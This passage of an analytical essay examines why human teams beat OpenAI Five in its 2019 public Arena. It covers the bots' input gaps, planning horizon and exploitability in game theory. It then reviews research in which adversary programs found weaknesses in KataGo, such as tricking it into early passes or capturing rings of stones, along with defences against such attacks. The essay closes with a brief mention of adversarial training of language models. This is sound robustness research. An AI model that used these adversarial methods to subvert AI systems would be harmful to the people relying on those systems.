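Some evidence suggests that the scripts did little harm. When OpenAI let the network choose which items to keep ready for use, the network learned to do this about as well as the script. The team removed this feature before the OG match because training had become unstable and they suspected that recent additions were the cause. Letting the network choose what to buy also gave promising results, but the team ran out of time to use them.

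Scripts can't be the main reason that split-pushing worked. Fixed item lists may have made it harder for the bots to defend their base, but the network controlled where heroes went, whether they fought and when they teleported, so no script prevented the bots from returning to defend.

### Gaps in what the bots could see

A bot can't respond well to something missing from its input. In 2017, OpenAI found that its one-on-one bot couldn't see an opponent teleporting. In June 2018, it said that OpenAI Five's input had until recently left out the areas covered by Shrapnel, an ability of the hero Sniper that rains projectiles on a patch of ground. The bots had learned to walk out of these areas when their health dropped, but not to avoid walking in.

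In nadipity's thread, the Reddit user RogueCarpet said that this was still the case in April 2019, and that the bots also detected Earthshaker's Fissure only when a hero failed to move as expected. suchenzang agreed in general terms, saying the team would forget to include some observations in any engineering project.

This would explain why one of the bots stood still behind a Fissure at the Benchmark, but the evidence is mixed. Berner and colleagues list area spells among the final inputs, as part of an 8-by-8 map of each hero's surroundings, and say that OpenAI improved this information in January 2019. The Arena version came after that change, so RogueCarpet may have been describing an older version. The map may also have been too coarse to show where a narrow wall lay.

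Jonathan Raiman, another of the developers, mentioned a different limit. OpenAI Five's input had room for a fixed number of units, including 30 creeps per side, enough for seven early waves. When there were more, the input included only those closest to the bots' own heroes. The creeps left out might be the ones that a split-pushing team had brought to an empty lane.

But this limit couldn't hide the attack itself. The input had room for all five enemy heroes and for 21 buildings on each side, more than enough for every tower, barracks and Ancient. It also included each building's recent health, so the network could detect an attack on a distant tower. Invisible heroes are just as hard for humans to see. Missing inputs may explain some mistakes around particular spells, but they don't explain the ten-win team's success well.

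Some gaps were hard even for OpenAI to recognise. nadipity said the team sometimes took a long time to realise that it was holding the bots back, for instance by not letting them see and attack the hero Gyrocopter's homing missile. FakePsyho said the bots had unexpected trouble with several tasks, including placing wards and choosing which barracks to destroy. He added that the team often couldn't tell whether a task was hard for AI or someone had made a programming mistake.

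### How far ahead the bots looked

Perhaps OpenAI Five neglected its buildings because it cared too little about the distant future. In training, each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Berner and colleagues define the time horizon as

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

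where $T$ is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. For $\gamma = 0.9993$ this gives $0.133/0.0007 = 190$ seconds, or about three minutes. Berner and colleagues give 180 seconds, because 0.9993 is a rounded value.

The table shows how much of its weight a reward kept after different delays:

| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five at the start | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
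| 180 seconds | Starting point of the horizon experiment | 72% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five at the end | 93% | 70% | 24% |

Berner and colleagues took a skilled bot with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the version it had started from, up to the longest they tried (6–12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. They concluded that the bot could learn to act for rewards that far away. The opponent was an earlier version of the same bot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer horizon helps against a patient human team.

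A long horizon also doesn't prove that a bot plans. OpenAI looked for more direct evidence by training small networks to read OpenAI Five's memory and predict which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy. Raiman said that, based on these predictions, heroes seemed to commit to particular towers and other objectives 60–90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, for example, the predictions for two heroes rose as the heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, then fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away.

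The predictions covered only attacks on enemy buildings, so they don't show how early the bots prepared to defend their own. A prediction can also be accurate even if the bot had no plan. An observer who sees a hero walking towards a tower with a creep wave can guess that the hero will attack it.

A short planning horizon is not a good explanation for the bots' failure to save their Ancient. In the invented base race, the humans needed about a minute to get from the first tower to the Ancient. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a loss one minute away counted for 93% of its full value when the bots were deciding whether to go home. Two-thirds of the reward for a building also accrued gradually as the building lost health, and each side's gain counted against the other, so the bots lost reward from the first hit on their tower.

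Short-term planning is a more plausible explanation for the slower part of split-pushing. A team that gives up good positions in the first ten minutes may not lose until minute 30, and in training a loss 20 minutes away counted for only 24% of its full weight. techyes' reprint of a 2018 Verge article, *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, describes how the Chinese veterans took advantage of this kind of delay. One player slowly collected gold while the other four kept the bots busy, and the bots didn't seem to notice until that player's hero was too strong. Mike Cook, the AI researcher who had commented on the matches live, called this normal for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

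The same article says the bots that lost at The International had a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes. That is exactly 840 seconds, so the figure is probably the horizon, and the half-life (the delay at which a reward loses half its weight) would be just under ten minutes. If so, those bots already had as long a horizon as the Arena version. OpenAI Five later won long games against professionals after more training, which suggests the horizon hadn't been the main problem.

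The horizon may have mattered more for what the copies discovered. With a horizon of 60 seconds, when a copy starts creep pulling, a tower that will fall four minutes later counts for less than 2% of its value, while the lost gold counts almost in full. OpenAI hasn't published the one-on-one bot's horizon. If it was that short, a copy that tried creep pulling would have had little reason to continue, and the others would have had little chance to practise against it.

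Because of how the bot was rewarded, self-play could also overlook a better way to win if it brought no extra gold, kills or buildings. While investigating a fault, one of the developers set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered bot won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the total reward about the same.

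After the Arena, OpenAI still didn't know how much OpenAI Five planned ahead. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI intended to use the results to study how much the bot relied on "macro-level decisions" and how much on snap judgements.

### Would more training have helped?

During the Arena, Brockman suggested that longer training would help the bot adapt. In a tweet quoted by Packt Hub (2019), he recalled that people had blamed the losses at The International on a lack of strategy, so OpenAI had trained the bot for longer. Now they were blaming its few Arena losses on a failure to adapt. "If we train for longer...???" he wrote.

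In May 2019, OpenAI began training a new bot, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and the network. Training took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Rerun's horizon never went above 360 seconds, less than half of OpenAI Five's, which is another reason to doubt that OpenAI Five needed a longer one. Rerun also avoided the months of changing rules and settings that the older network had trained through. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower standard than a bot trained from scratch and kept many characteristics from early in training. Its preference for big group fights may have been one of them.

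But OpenAI didn't report any games between Rerun and the teams that had won in the Arena, or any test of Rerun against their tactics. Rerun also learned through self-play, with much the same scripts and inputs. Its 98% win rate against OpenAI Five could have come from playing the same kind of game better, even if neither ever attacked a lane the other had left undefended.

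## Did the Arena show that OpenAI Five was robust?

GamesBeat quotes Greg Brockman as saying that the Arena tested whether the bot was exploitable "given the entire Internet trying to break it". He said nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed game bots have, which made OpenAI more confident that AI systems it released in future could be made "robust and hard to subvert".

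He was probably right that there was no easy exploit, or at least that none spread, since most of the winners were very strong players. OpenAI Five was a clear improvement on the one-on-one bot, which had also learned by self-play but which players had beaten with simple tricks.

But hand-programmed bots are a low standard. Before the event, OpenAI had set a higher one by asking how far OpenAI Five was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". Within four days, one team had beaten the same frozen policy ten times, mostly by split-pushing. Split-pushing can be hard to carry out and still work reliably for players who master it.

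### What exploitability measures

In game theory, a policy's exploitability is how well the best possible counter-strategy would do against it. The definition applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-sided game of this kind, each side can guarantee itself a certain average result by playing well enough, and this result is called the value of the game. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of playing strategy $\sigma$ against a fixed policy $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of the game, then

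$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) define it this way.

Dota 2 can be modeled as a two-player game in which each team is one player, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If both teams have the same options and an equal chance of starting on either side of the map, the value of the game is 0.5. A policy's exploitability is 0 if no strategy beats it more than half the time, and 0.5, the maximum, if some strategy beats it every time.

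AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that a policy can't be exploited if it plays a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Self-play is meant to approximate such an equilibrium but doesn't always reach one.

A win rate over thousands of teams is weak evidence of how exploitable a program is, because it depends on what those teams happened to try. Suppose a program always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. Anyone can beat it every time by choosing paper, but if 994 of 1,000 visitors choose scissors and six choose paper, it still wins 99.4% of its games, the same share as OpenAI Five won in the Arena.

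If one method wins 70% of its games against a policy, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.2, because the best method must do at least as well. Thousands of Arena teams never won, but their losses don't put an upper limit on exploitability, because they show only that what those teams tried didn't work for them.

### Ten wins in a row

The ten-win team is therefore the best evidence from the Arena about exploitability. If the team had the same chance $p$ of winning each game, its chance of winning ten in a row was $p^{10}$. At even odds, that is 1 in 1,024. To find a lower limit for $p$ at 95% confidence, one looks for the value at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

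$$p^{10} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.74.$$

On this calculation, the team's chance of winning each game was above 74%, and OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.24.

The calculation would be sound if someone had picked out this team before it played, but people noticed the team because it had the best record. Ten heads in a row from one coin are suspicious, but if 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets ten heads.

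The table corrects for this. It supposes that a number of equally good teams each played ten games, and gives the win chance at which there would be a 5% chance of at least one perfect record:

| Teams that each played ten games | Lower limit for the win chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 29 (every team that beat the bot) | 53% |
| 725 (the most that 7,257 games allow) | 38% |

The streak is barely enough to show that the team was more likely to win than lose if we assume 29 teams, and not enough if we assume 725.

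The last row is much too cautious, though, because the teams weren't equally good. The 29 winning teams seem to have played about 175 games in total. The 28 teams other than the ten-win team won roughly one game in five, and a team winning at that rate would win ten in a row far less than once in a million tries. Luck may have made the best team look better than it was, but it can't explain the whole gap between that team and the rest.

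The ten wins also may not have been consecutive. GamesBeat lists the teams that won two or three games in a row and adds in brackets that "one team won 10". If the team won ten games out of 20, for example, the lower limit for its chance of winning a game would be only 30%. But if it lost the first ten while working out its method and then won the next ten, the early losses would not be evidence against the method.

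### Better play or an exploit?

OpenAI itself soon produced a much higher minimum for OpenAI Five's exploitability. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Because Rerun's policy is one possible counter-strategy, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.48, almost the maximum.

This doesn't refute Brockman, because Rerun may simply have been better at Dota 2. Exploitability counts every way of winning, including playing better. Wang and colleagues therefore don't count it as an attack when someone beats a program just by training a stronger one. They look for a circle in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. Such an attacker must be winning through a particular weakness in the program.

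Nobody tested the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times by having it use the same tactics against human teams that OpenAI Five could beat. Good human teams know how to counter those tactics, so it is plausible that the team exploited a weakness in OpenAI Five, but it may also have been strong enough to beat most human teams.

Almost any policy in a complicated game has some strategy that beats it, so how much effort it takes to find one is a more useful measure of robustness than whether one exists. The Arena results are harder to interpret by that measure.

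### How hard people tried

N0tail thought OG would need to play 50 games before it could win reliably. At 45 minutes each, those games would have taken more than 37 hours, or nearly half of the Arena. Hardly anyone who took part can have had that much practice.

People also had less reason to practise, since there was no known prize, whereas Valve had offered 50 prizes in 2017. Alpha Red is the only professional team that reports name among the winners, and there is no sign that many others prepared seriously. With more time and better preparation, players might well have found other weaknesses or easier ways to exploit the known ones.

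The 17-hero limit probably helped OpenAI Five by ruling out many surprises, but it also gave players less to learn before they could focus on the bot's habits.

The winners' skill is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, but who the attackers are also matters for Brockman's wider claim. A weakness that only experts can exploit is a small problem in a public game, but a larger one in a system that experts have good reason to attack.

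### Tencent's larger test

A year later, the Chinese company Tencent ran a much bigger public test with bots for Honor of Kings, a five-a-side mobile game of the same type as Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the bots won 627,280 of 642,047 matches (97.7%) between 1 and 5 May 2020.

Tencent avoided several of the Arena's limits. Its public test admitted only top-ranked players, let them play repeatedly, and gave winners an honorary title and in-game rewards. The bots and their opponents chose from 40 heroes, and players could buy any item. Before the public test, professionals who were encouraged to try different strategies had played 42 matches over ten weeks and won two.

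Humans won 2.3% of the public matches against Tencent's bots, about four times their share in the Arena. Tencent's bots weren't necessarily weaker than OpenAI Five, since less skilled players couldn't enter those matches. The games also differ. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that Honor of Kings has a smaller map, fewer hero abilities and usually shorter matches than Dota 2.

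The test was large enough to make the average very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.66% to 97.74%, but even a precise average is weak evidence about exploitability. The paper's main text doesn't break down the humans' 14,767 wins by player. They could have come from thousands of people who each won once, or partly from a few groups who had found a reliable method. A team that won 100 games in a row would have lowered the bots' win rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. The Arena was far smaller, but its results at least show that one team won ten times.

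Tencent had also tested a one-on-one bot at the ChinaJoy games fair in 2019. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that anyone who beat it received a phone worth 600 dollars, and that players won four of 2,100 matches. So one-on-one bots trained by reinforcement learning don't all lose to easy tricks the way OpenAI's did in 2017, even when players can win a prize.

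### Programs trained to find weaknesses

Researchers have since found a more thorough way to look for weaknesses than inviting the public to play. They freeze a policy and train a second program, called an adversary, only to beat it. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Like OpenAI Five, KataGo learned by self-play, but it also searches through possible future moves. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond in any position. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

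The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

They repeated the attack on the version with this rule, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the stones. This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 36 of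 50 games.

The adversary was bad enough at Go to lose to amateurs, so it met the researchers' test for an exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used its strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their attack. The comparison with the Arena is imperfect, because most of those people were using KataGo to practise or analyse games, whereas the Arena's players were trying to beat the bot. Still, years of public use failed to reveal a method that a person could learn, so four days of public play seem like weak evidence that no such method exists against OpenAI Five.

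Nobody has published an attack of this kind on OpenAI Five, and it would probably have taken a lot of computing power. Training the ring-capturing adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The same share of OpenAI Five's training would be about 108 petaflop/s-days, more than 13 times what OpenAI used for the one-on-one bot. An actual attack could need much more or much less. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

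### Can training remove such weaknesses?

Brockman argued in 2017 that a bot wouldn't fall for a strategy again once it had learned it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs and found that this is only partly true. Training a program on an attack protected it from that attack with little compute, but the researchers could then train a new adversary that beat it, often with a variation on the same attack.

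The table shows how often the new adversaries won, with the original attack for comparison. A program that examines more positions per move is generally harder to beat.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training from hand-picked positions (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| More training of the same kind (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
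| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in the middle of the ring attack. OpenAI did something similar when it added the early Magic Wand to its bot's training. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but it still lost to attacks that used larger rings and to an unrelated trick that made it give away two stones for no reason.

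Over nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary. They then trained a new adversary separately, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder but had not stopped them.

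Tseng and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability by replacing it with another type. The new type was vulnerable too, so they suspect the cause is self-play, which may discourage exploration. In their plain-language account, *Beyond the Board*, they also suggest that self-play may reinforce predictable patterns.

If OpenAI Five was similar to the Go programs, OpenAI could probably have trained it to stop the ten-win team's exact method, but a variation might still have worked. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks could eventually make a Go program fully robust. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in their nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

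Results from smaller games are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The longer it trained, the harder it was for new adversaries to exploit, though these adversaries used small networks and may have missed weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adversaries were less successful against policies trained with methods such as league training, which AlphaStar used, than against a policy trained in a single-player setting.

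Changing self-play itself can also help. *GARIP* (2026) tested a version that ties the learner to a running average of its earlier policies. This made programs harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the hardest program to exploit.

*GPT-Red* (2026) is the work closest to the future systems Brockman had in mind. It reports that training an attacking language model and a defending one against each other made the defender more resistant, even to attacks withheld from its training.
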